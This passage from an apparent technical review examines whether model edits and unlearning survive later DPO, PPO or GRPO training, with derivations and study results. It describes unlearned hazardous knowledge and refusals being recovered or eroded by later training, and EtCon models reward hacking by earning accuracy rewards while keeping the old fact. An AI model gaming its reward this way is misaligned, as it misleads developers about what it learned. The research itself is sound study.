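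Knowledge that survived unlearning can be distinguished from knowledge gained in later fine-tuning by giving the same later training to a control model that never learned the forget set. Let $A_u$ be the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten topic after that training and $A_0$ the control's. The rise in the control's accuracy shows how much a model can learn about the topic from the later data alone, and $A_u - A_0$ estimates how much of the unlearned model's accuracy comes from knowledge that survived in its weights. If $A_u = A_0$, the later training has revealed no knowledge that unlearning failed to remove.

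Image classifiers show how much this control can matter. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested a network trained without one of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The network recognised no pictures from the missing class at first, but after the paper's relearning procedure it recognised 32.7% of them on average. Without the control, the same result in an unlearned network would look like a failure of unlearning.

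Experimenters who work with large language models need a substitute for this control that takes less compute. One is to teach the model invented facts, as TOFU does with its fictitious authors, and keep a copy from before it learned them. Another is to run the later training on some of the forgotten facts and test only on others that nobody could infer from them. The held-out questions on Salem and the other historical topics follow this pattern. It works less well for virology, where knowing one fact often makes it easier to infer another. Experimenters should also run the later training on the pre-edit model, to check that it doesn't destroy the knowledge being tested. Wang and colleagues did this, and the original model's accuracy on WMDP fell only from 64% to 63%. They had no control that had never learned the material, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 58% that the RMU model reached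 came from old knowledge and how much from new skill at answering questions. But the later training used maths problems and film reviews, which are unlikely to have taught the model much biology.

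## What changes when the later stage is preference optimisation

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. A preference stage also depends on a reference model, on comparisons or rewards, on the penalty strength $\beta$, and often on answers that the model itself produces during training. Any of these can determine whether an edit survives, such as one that moves the Space Needle to Paris. Hardly anyone has run a preference stage after an edit, so it is easier to work out these effects from theory than to find published measurements of them.

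### The reference model

DPO relies on the fact that, for a given prompt, the policy $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ maximises the RLHF objective. Here $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write the reward as $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$ and substitute it into the objective $J(\pi)$, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. This leads to the form that Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) use in *Retaining by Doing*:

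$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. For an edited fact, only the new and the old answer matter. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{new}})}{\pi^*(y_{\text{old}})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{old}})} + \frac{r(y_{\text{new}})-r(y_{\text{old}})}{\beta}.$$

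The left side is the edit margin after ideal training. It equals the reference model's margin plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. The trained model's margin at the start of the preference stage doesn't appear in the equation.

Suppose the preference data do include the Space Needle prompt. The pre-edit model gives "Paris" 1% and "Seattle" 99%, a margin of −4.6. The edited model gives "Paris" 90% and "Seattle" 10%, a margin of 2.2. The optimum depends on the settings as follows.

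| Reference model | $\beta$ | Reward advantage of "Seattle" | Probability of "Paris" at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-edit | any | 0 | 1% |
| Edited | any | 0 | 90% |
| Edited | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Edited | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Edited | 1 | 0.5 | 85% |

If the pre-edit model is the reference, the edit disappears even though both cities receive the same reward. Getting "Paris" back to 90% at $\beta = 0.1$ would require its reward to be 0.68 higher than the other city's. A developer could use the pre-edit reference by accident, for instance by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them to save memory, and reusing them after an edit.

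### Preference pairs and the strength of the penalty

DPO has no explicit reward, so the preference pairs determine the reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people choose "Seattle" over "Paris" in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, the reward advantage of "Seattle" is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. An advantage of 0.2 corresponds to 55% of comparisons, and 0.5 to 62%. So at $\beta = 0.1$, a fairly mild preference for the old answer is enough to remove the edit.

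The old answer overtakes the new one when its advantage exceeds $\beta$ times the reference model's edit margin, a threshold of 0.22 in the example. With a margin of 8, the threshold would be 0.8. Raising $\beta$ also raises the threshold, but it limits everything else the model is meant to learn in the preference stage. A stronger edit would probably protect the new answer with fewer side effects, provided it doesn't damage other knowledge.

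Real preference datasets usually have only one verdict per pair, so $\beta$ limits how far the model moves less than the formula suggests. If the verdict is "Seattle", the DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, and it doesn't reach a minimum at any finite gap, whatever the value of $\beta$. How far the model moves depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the other pairs in the data.

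### Where the formula stops applying

The optimum holds only for prompts that the training covers, and none of the helpfulness pairs in the running case mention the Space Needle. For prompts about it, using the edited model as the reference therefore doesn't protect the answer "Paris", and using the pre-edit model doesn't directly restore the answer "Seattle".

A pre-edit reference could still weaken the edit indirectly. Edits often alter the model's behaviour on neighbouring subjects, as AlphaEdit's loss of specificity showed. If the preference data cover some of those subjects, a penalty for diverging from the pre-edit model would push the weights to undo these side effects, and might weaken the edit too. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

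Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Suppose DPO starts from the edited model and trains on a pair that prefers "Seattle" to "Paris". If the edited model is also the reference, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss gives the pair's gradient a weight of 0.5. If the pre-edit model is the reference, the gap between the log-ratios starts at −6.8, and the weight is 0.66 at $\beta = 0.1$. The first steps against the edit are then about a third stronger, but a short run could still end before the probability of "Paris" has fallen very far.

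*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports an extreme case from the safety training of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers tried three times to use DPO to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt the training metrics were nearly perfect (a reward margin of 1.0 and an accuracy of about 1), yet the model still refused none of the 16 held-out requests. These metrics measure how the probabilities of two given answers have changed relative to the reference model, not which answer the model will begin to write by itself. At $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a reward margin of 1.0 means that DPO has shifted the log-probability gap by 10 towards the refusal. If the reference model had favoured compliance by 50, the trained model would still favour it by 40.

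This result comes from one small model with little data, but it matters for any test of edit survival. If the preference stage had no effect on the model's behaviour, an edit will survive it, and experimenters will learn nothing about the edit. They need to check in free generation that the preference stage worked before they count the surviving edits.

Evaluators should also track the probabilities of both answers, as well as the difference between them (the edit margin). *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) notes that DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected answers more than it raises that of preferred ones. If "Paris" appears in a rejected answer, its probability may move to a third city, such as Portland. The model could then answer "Portland" even though the edit margin is still positive.

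### When the rewards oppose the earlier change

A reward conflict arises when the preference stage rewards behaviour that the edit or unlearning was meant to remove. The clearest case is unlearning by refusal, which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the forgotten answer. Helpfulness data may contain similar pairs with the preference reversed, because annotators often prefer an informative answer to an evasive one.

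The formula shows roughly how fragile such a refusal can be. Suppose the reference is an unlearned model that refuses a virology question 95% of the time and answers it otherwise. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.3 for the informative answer lowers the refusal rate to about 49%, and an advantage of 0.5 lowers it to 11%.

Preference pairs could weaken the refusals taught by unlearning even if they don't mention virology. Developers often include pairs that train a chat model not to refuse harmless questions. If the model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse on every topic, these pairs could also make it less likely to refuse on the forgotten topics. JensUn's refusals spread slightly from the forgotten topics to neighbouring ones, so later training against refusal could plausibly spread in the other direction. Training a better reply during unlearning may partly remedy this.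 *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) describes methods that specify what the model should write after unlearning, including structured refusals. A coherent explanation of why the model won't answer might lose fewer preference comparisons than a bare "No idea".

Other unlearning methods do not train the model to refuse, so preference optimisation has no refusal to reverse. An RMU model may write meaningless text about viruses, which any reasonably accurate reward model would score badly. The replacement for that text depends on where the training answers come from. A DPO pair can supply a correct virology answer as the preferred one, which in effect teaches the topic again. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces itself, so it cannot reinforce a correct answer if none is sampled.

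In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO for the unlearning itself. The reward was 1 for readable answers that revealed nothing about a chosen algorithm and 0 for everything else. At first the model's answers typically earned 0, which left GRPO almost no signal, so they had to fine-tune the model on refusals first.

Their later tests suggest that a lack of correct samples is a weak safeguard for knowledge that a model can work out. After Qwen3-4B-Thinking had unlearned Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, it still succeeded in 55.5% of trials on problems designed to require it, with feedback on failed attempts but no hints. For nine of the twenty algorithms, none of the three models succeeded without hints. Zhao and colleagues didn't train the models further in these tests, but a GRPO run that rewarded fast code would presumably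 sample the recovered solutions and reinforce them. A virus's exact name or a date in a historical record would be much harder to rediscover this way.

Preference optimisation can work against edits in the same way. "Paris" is false, so a reward for factual accuracy would favour "Seattle". Real edits usually replace an outdated fact with a current one, but a reward model whose training ended before the fact changed may score the outdated answer higher.

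### Screening the preference data

A search for the edited subjects and the forgotten topic should cover the answers as well as the prompts, because a request for a travel plan may have the Space Needle in its preferred answer. The pre-edit and edited models make a second check possible, one that needs no keywords. For each pair, the developer can compute

$$s = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{edited}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{edited}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y_l\mid x)} .$$

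This is the gap inside the DPO loss, with the edited model as the trained model and the pre-edit model as the reference. It measures how far the edit or unlearning moved the model towards the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It should be close to zero for most pairs. If unlearning lowered the log-probability of an informative virology answer by 40 and raised that of a refusal by 10, a pair that prefers the informative answer has $s = -50$, and training on it would push directly against the unlearning. Long answers accumulate larger differences, so it makes sense to compare each pair with unrelated pairs of similar length. The score follows from the loss, but no study seems to have tested it as a filter.

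PPO and GRPO don't use preference pairs, so the developer can instead give the reward model two versions of an answer that differ only in the edited fact, divide the difference in reward by $\beta$, and compare the result with the edit margin. For unlearning, the two versions would be a refusal and a correct answer.

The developer can then remove the conflicting pairs or relabel them so that "Paris" or the refusal is the preferred response. Relabelling may be the better choice in a product, but in an experiment it would repeat the edit during the preference stage, so the result would no longer show whether the original edit survived.

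Removing pairs by topic may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that seemingly neutral DPO data can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users even when they are wrong. The tendency came from the models that generated the answers, so the paper recommends taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Its experiments cover only the OLMo and Tülu model families, train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and don't involve unlearning. By analogy, a developer should compare how often the preferred and rejected answers contain refusals across the whole dataset. If the rejected answers came mostly from a more cautious model, every pair may slightly train the model against refusing.

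### Answers sampled from the current model

Training is *on-policy* when the current model generates the answers, as in PPO and GRPO, and *off-policy* when other models or people wrote them, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The difference could matter a great deal for an edited fact. If a model has been edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its own answers about American landmarks will mostly put it there, while an unedited model's answers will put it in Seattle. Training that rewards a friendly tone can reinforce whichever city the answer contains.

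*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect on-policy training to preserve more. The result covers policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. Under certain conditions, training converges to the policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model among those that always earn the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for any one-word answer, and the edited model says "Paris" 54% of the time, says "Seattle" 6% and rambles otherwise. The closest policy that never rambles says "Paris" 90% of the time and "Seattle" 10%, so the edit margin hasn't changed. The starting model acts as a reference even though $\beta$ is zero. The proof assumes a convex family of policies, which a transformer doesn't generally provide, so for real models the claim depends on experiments.

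In those experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the resulting models on six benchmarks of older skills. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO lost much less of their earlier abilities.

They then compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions to find out why. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, used fixed correct and incorrect answers and forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the current model therefore mattered more than learning from incorrect answers. SimPO was the closest of the four to ordinary DPO, and its result suggests that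 DPO on a fixed dataset may preserve an edit no better than supervised fine-tuning does. But DPO does have a reference model, and *Surgical Post-Training* argues that the implicit KL constraint in such objectives also helps preserve earlier knowledge, so DPO might well fall between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions, supervised fine-tuning raised the target score by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the target score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. On instruction following, supervised fine-tuning raised the target score more than GRPO did (25.2 points against 18.4), but it lowered the average on other tasks by 27.8 points, compared with 3.4 for GRPO. The other tasks included two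 safety datasets.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their runs, but the choice of reference could still matter. Their reference was the starting model, so the penalty and on-policy sampling both favoured staying close to it. If a developer starts from the edited model and uses the pre-edit model as the reference, sampling would favour staying close to the edited model while the penalty would favour returning to the pre-edit one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states a related assumption in its theory, that KL-regularised reinforcement learning retains old behaviour when the target distribution includes that behaviour. If the reference is the pre-edit model and the reward favours neither the edited nor the original behaviour, the target distribution leaves out the edit.

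Some of the protection may be possible with less compute. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the current model generated new answers at the start of every epoch. Generating all the answers once, from the initial model, wasn't enough. Refreshing DPO pairs every epoch might help in the same way, though they didn't test DPO.

Forgetting also depends on which model wrote the off-policy answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark outside the training tasks, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that supervised training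 can shift earlier predictions even when the labels are correct, if it also teaches a new style. This may be relevant to preference pairs, which mostly teach style, but the analysis doesn't cover DPO.

It is less clear whether KL divergence explains the pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variance in a small image experiment and 71% in their language models. But Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. In one comparison on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning retained earlier tasks better than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger divergence.

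For an edit, it would be safer to measure the divergence on the edited prompts themselves, because a small divergence on the helpfulness prompts doesn't guarantee a small change on the edited ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss of reward on an earlier task by the KL divergence on that task's own prompts. If the reward is 1 for "Paris" and 0 for anything else, then by the same argument the probability of "Paris" can fall by at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 on the Space Needle prompt therefore limits the drop to 10 percentage points.

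Benchmark averages can also hide the loss of individual facts. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked an ordinary GRPO run over 450 steps and found that, of about 500 validation prompts the model had solved at some point, it was getting roughly 190 wrong again. Some of these reversals may be chance, since a model can solve a hard problem once by luck. Still, a benchmark score can stay stable while many answers change in both directions, and a developer who has edited a particular fact needs to know whether that edit survived. Chen and colleagues found in a simulation that reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting on average when the target is too far from what the model already does.

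### GRPO after an edit: EtCon

Only one published study, *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), appears to run reinforcement learning after a located edit. Li, Wang and colleagues propose using GRPO to make edits work better. They argue that many edits look successful only because the usual tests compare the probabilities of given answers, or supply the correct beginning of an answer. In their own test, the model reasons step by step and writes a complete answer, which GPT-4.1 marks as correct or incorrect. *Reliability* is the score on the edited questions, *generalisation* the score on rephrased versions, and *locality* the score on unrelated questions.

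The researchers made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time, using either AlphaEdit or FT-M, which fine-tunes a chosen MLP layer on the new answers. They then ran GRPO on the edited questions, with eight generated answers per question and the edited model as the reference. The reward was a weighted sum of four checks: whether the final answer matched the new fact (weight 0.7), the output was free of extraneous text (0.15), the reasoning agreed with the answer (0.1) and the format was right (0.05).

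| Starting model | Reliability before → after GRPO | Generalisation before → after | Locality before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.8 → 5.2 | 2.4 → 4.7 | 38.6 → 38.4 |
| FT-M | 16.6 → 62.9 | 15.5 → 52.7 | 29.3 → 24.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7 → 50.4 | 14.0 → 38.7 | 6.3 → 5.4 |

GRPO raised reliability by 32 to 46 points after an edit, but in the row without an edit it taught the model almost none of the new facts, even with the same questions and reward. The edits had evidently stored something that the model rarely used when it wrote its own answers, and GRPO made it use the new facts much more often.

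Sampling probably explains most of the difference. If the unedited model had a 2.8% chance of giving the new answer on each question, about one in five groups of eight would contain a success, and GRPO would have had plenty to reinforce. The small improvement suggests that the chance was close to zero for most questions. An edit can change this by making the new answer appear just often enough for GRPO to reinforce it, even if the answer remains unlikely.

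The other results show the same pattern. EtCon's own editing method, TPSFT, fine-tunes selected MLP layers while limiting how far each edit can change the probabilities. On CounterFact, TPSFT alone gave a reliability of 3.3%, and GRPO raised it to 67.1%. A developer who looked only at the model's free answers before GRPO would have concluded that the edit had failed.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in this experiment. Without the check for extraneous text, reliability fell from 67.1% to 56.1% and generalisation from 53.4% to 22.4%. Without the consistency check, they fell to 51.6% and 27.2%. The models had learned to earn the accuracy reward without properly adopting the new fact. When asked for the citizenship of the football manager Fernando Santos, which the edit had changed from Portugal to the United States, one model reasoned that he was Portuguese, gave the United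 States as its answer and added a correction inside the answer. Another gave both countries. The old fact was clearly still available to these models after the edit and GRPO.

The choice of layers to edit also affected the results. With TPSFT and GRPO on Llama and zsRE, editing layers 7–11 gave a reliability of 73.5%, generalisation of 63.1% and locality of 30.2%. Editing layers 17–21 gave 76.7%, 53.2% and 17.3%. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results in later layers to reward hacking, caused by a conflict between old knowledge in early layers and new knowledge in later ones. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because reliability was slightly higher in the later layers.

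GRPO did not repair a model that editing had badly damaged. When Li and colleagues used AlphaEdit to edit facts from QAEdit, another editing dataset, into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reliability and locality fell to zero, and the score on the Chinese exam C-Eval dropped from 79.5 to 23.0. GRPO changed none of these numbers, and the reward curve was flat, as one would expect if every sampled answer was equally bad.

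EtCon provides limited evidence on whether edits survive later training because its reward favours the edited facts. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.7 for the new answer would add 7 to the edit margin at the optimum. An ordinary preference stage would add nothing to the margin or might even reduce it. The experiment shows that located edits can persist through GRPO and become more effective under a favourable reward, but it has no condition in which the reward ignores the edited facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the later training was supervised and unrelated to the edits, and it generally weakened them.

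### The missing test on general preferences

No published study appears to run DPO, PPO or GRPO on general data after a located edit or unlearning and then measure how much of the earlier change remains. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) comes close, because it uses general preference pairs unrelated to the edited facts. But it trains on them together with the edits, to keep the model's writing from deteriorating, so it doesn't test whether the edits survive a separate later stage. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) applies editing, unlearning and compression one after another and finds that their order matters, but it doesn't include a preference stage. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why harmless data can bring back unlearned knowledge, but it covers only supervised fine-tuning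 as the later stage.

The closest evidence from a full-sized preference stage concerns pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pretraining data contained different portrayals of AI. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO training on 270,000 pairs. The models pretrained on more positive portrayals remained better aligned than the baselines. DPO on this scale doesn't necessarily erase an earlier difference between models, even when the preference data include relevant safety examples. But pretraining can spread a general tendency across a whole network, while a located edit changes one fact in a few layers. The edit might be easier to overwrite because it is small, or more likely to survive because little of the preference data concerns it.

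## Whether an earlier edit disturbs preference optimisation

A developer who edits a model before running DPO also needs the DPO to succeed. A direct test would run DPO on both the edited and the pre-edit model, then compare the final preference score, the number of steps and the stability of training. The evidence here is less direct. Two studies measure how thousands of edits change a model's weights and activations, and another compares later supervised fine-tuning with and without a prior edit.

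An edit can lower the score at the start of the preference stage without lowering it at the end. Suppose a good answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. The pre-edit model gives a good answer half the time, but a careless edit reduces this to 5%. If each model serves as its own reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum gives a good answer more than 99.9% of the time from either start. At $\beta = 1$, it does so 73% of the time from the pre-edit model but only 13% from the edited model, because the stronger KL penalty keeps the model close to its damaged state. Real training may fall short of the optimum, particularly with GRPO if the edited model rarely samples a good answer.

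### How much the edited matrices grow

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, PMET (another located method) and MEND. The norms of the edited matrices kept rising with all four methods.

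The same study found that the norms of Llama-2-7B's attention and MLP matrices also rose without editing. They rose after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code, after full fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions, and after fine-tuning on those questions with LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. Gupta and colleagues believe that this growth does no harm because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and none of the three kinds of training was preference optimisation.

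A short calculation shows why growth is the usual outcome. For an update $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$,

$$\lVert W+\Delta\rVert_F^2 = \lVert W\rVert_F^2 + 2\langle W,\Delta\rangle + \lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\langle W,\Delta\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The norm can fall only if $\Delta$ points against $W$ strongly enough to outweigh the last term, and an update that writes a new fact has no particular reason to do so.

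In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) followed the growth much further, over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B made in batches of 100 to the second MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8. The norms of these matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit. If the 100 updates to a matrix were equal in size and at right angles to the original matrix and to one another, each would have to be 17% as large as the original to double the norm, and about as large as the original to increase it tenfold. MEMIT's updates must therefore have become very large or repeatedly pushed in similar directions.

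These figures describe extreme cases. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the model preferred the new answer to the old one for only 50% of the edited facts, which makes it a poor starting point for DPO. AlphaEdit's model preferred the new answer for 73%. A single edit, such as one that places the Space Needle in Paris, should change the norm very little, so any problem with norms mainly concerns developers who keep editing the same layers.

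The edited layers also come to dominate the model's hidden state. Every layer adds its attention and MLP outputs to this state, so when one output grows, the final sum points more in its direction. On Wikipedia text, layer 8's MLP output accounted for 1% of the summed norms of all these outputs before editing, 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. After MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues argue that this helps the edits override information from other layers but also damages the model's other abilities.

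Their remedy, ENCORE, makes two changes to MEMIT. It adds a penalty $\lambda_n\lVert\hat W - W\rVert_F^2$ to the least-squares problem, which adds $\lambda_n I$ to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. It also stops the search for each new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every context used for the search. After 10,000 edits with ENCORE, the edit succeeded for 89% of the facts, the layers' shares of the activation norm were close to those in the original model, and performance on six standard tasks was maintained.

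The penalty alone raised MEMIT's edit success from 50% to 86%, but the model's text remained repetitive. Early stopping alone improved fluency much more than the penalty did, but improved edit success less. It may also make edits easier for a preference stage to reverse. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average probability of an edited answer from 0.77 to 0.41, which probably leaves a smaller margin for preference training to overcome.

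### From large outputs to distorted gradients

Neither norm study trains the edited models further, so the effect on a preference stage is an inference from how transformers compute gradients. A Llama model normalises the final hidden state before turning it into token scores. Leaving out a learned rescaling, the normalised vector is $\sqrt d\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector, the gradient with respect to $h$ is

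$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert h\rVert}\big(I-\hat h\hat h^{\top}\big)g, \qquad \hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Doubling the length of the hidden state halves the gradient that flows back from this point to every layer. The matrix in brackets also removes the gradient's component along $h$. When the edited layers dominate, $h$ points mostly in the direction of their output.

In an edited MLP, the gradient on the key is $W_{\text{out}}^{\top}$ times the gradient on the layer's output. A larger $W_{\text{out}}$ therefore increases the gradients for $W_{\text{in}}$ in the same layer and for earlier parts of the network. If $W_{\text{out}}$ grew tenfold in every direction and the final hidden state grew fivefold, the gradient for $W_{\text{in}}$ would roughly double, while the gradient for the last layer's output matrix would fall to a fifth of its former size.

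AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of the gradient's size, so multiplying the gradient by a constant has little effect on the step. But the same step in $W_{\text{in}}$ would still change the layer's output by up to ten times as much as before the edit, so a learning rate that suits the pre-edit model could be too high for the edited one.

The direction of the effect may also vary between models and editing methods. In their earlier study, Gupta and colleagues found that hidden states after the edited layer became shorter, not longer. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT2-XL, those at layer 40 were about half their original length, which would roughly double the gradient there. The hidden states also moved to a different region of representation space. Simple classifiers could tell the original model's layers apart with almost perfect accuracy, but they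 began to assign the edited model's activations to the wrong layers. Preference optimisation after these edits therefore has to train later layers on inputs unlike those they received before, even if the gradients are unchanged.

### Downstream scores with and without an edit

The closest evidence on whether an edit makes later training less effective comes from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), which used supervised fine-tuning as the later training. The table gives the average percentage drop in scores on the fine-tuning tasks when the model had been edited first, with the standard deviation across configurations in brackets. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that separates each weight's size from its direction.

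| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.17 (12.72) | 5.19 (8.68) | 5.87 (4.66) |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.27 (8.05) | 10.81 (15.17) | 5.93 (8.00) |
| GPT2-XL | −0.38 (2.87) | 2.07 (9.05) | 8.85 (9.32) |
| Average | 14.69 | 6.02 | 6.88 |

The average drop for full fine-tuning comes almost entirely from Llama-2. Most of the other drops are hard to distinguish from chance. When Cheng and colleagues changed only the random seed, the standard deviation of the downstream score was about 2% for Llama-2, 4 to 5% for GPT-J and 5 to 9% for GPT2-XL. They ran this check only for LoRA and DoRA, so there is no estimate of seed noise for the largest drop in the table.

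The baseline for the percentages is also unclear. Cheng and colleagues describe comparing the edited model with the same model after fine-tuning, but their table also has figures for models with no fine-tuning, which make sense only if the baseline is an unedited model. Each figure therefore seems to be a loss relative to an unedited model that received the same fine-tuning. But a 37% loss on Llama-2 is hard to reconcile with their statement that edited and unedited models perform comparably after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also erased most of that model's edits, so the training itself may have been unusually disruptive.

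Later training seems able to repair much of the damage from editing. Editing lowered GPT-J's downstream score by 57% on average, but the drop was only 5 to 7% after fine-tuning. A preference stage may repair less, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate correct answers, and neither DPO nor GRPO does this.

Norm growth doesn't explain the pattern well. Cheng and colleagues report that MEMIT generally preserved fine-tuning performance better than AlphaEdit, although MEMIT's norms grew far more in the experiment on Llama-3-8B. The editing schedule might explain this, since a single large batch of edits needn't enlarge the matrices as much as 100 successive ones. A repeat of the comparison would be more informative if it recorded the norms alongside the downstream scores.

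### When unlearning helps

Unlearning can also move a model towards the behaviour that preference optimisation rewards. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) use it as a substitute for DPO or PPO. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), determines which dispreferred answers the model should unlearn, and how strongly.

This is a bi-level problem, one optimisation inside another. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\ell_i$ the gradient-ascent loss on dispreferred answer $i$, and $J$ the expected reward of the model's answers. U2A looks for non-negative weights $\omega_i$ that add up to 1 and solve

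$$\max_{\omega}\; J\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big) - \mu\sum_i\sqrt{\omega_i}, \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i\omega_i\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The inner problem on the right unlearns the answers according to their weights without moving far from $\theta_0$. The outer problem chooses the weights that give the highest reward after unlearning, and the term with $\mu$ favours a small selection. For one answer, with $\lambda = 1$, the change in reward is approximately

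$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega_i}{2}\,\nabla J(\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_0).$$

Unlearning an answer helps when the two gradients point in opposing directions, because a step that lowers $\ell_i$ then raises the reward.

The method starts with the answers that have the largest estimated gains, unlearns them, recalculates the gains of the rest and adds the best of them. It then adjusts the weights and repeats until the improvement becomes small. The exact calculation needs second derivatives of the loss, which Feng and colleagues replace with a constant to make the computation feasible. Their formula for the gain also includes the derivative of $\sqrt{\omega_i}$, which is infinite for an answer with zero weight, so in practice the ranking of unselected answers has to rely on the gradient product.

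To test whether the choice of answers matters, they had Llama-2 unlearn random groups of 32 dispreferred answers from SafeRLHF (harmful answers), UltraFeedback (unhelpful ones) and HaluEval (hallucinations). Unlearning some groups raised the reward, while unlearning others lowered it. Groups with a high proportion of low-reward tokens usually helped, but unlearning the others could also suppress useful text. They report only this analysis for HaluEval. The final rewards on the other two datasets are below, and higher is better.

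| Model and data | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with U2A | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, SafeRLHF | −20.4 | −19.1 | −16.0 | −8.1 | −8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeRLHF | −19.8 | −18.0 | −7.6 | −7.2 | −8.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | −8.6 | −8.3 | −7.2 | −6.7 | −7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | −5.0 | −4.8 | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

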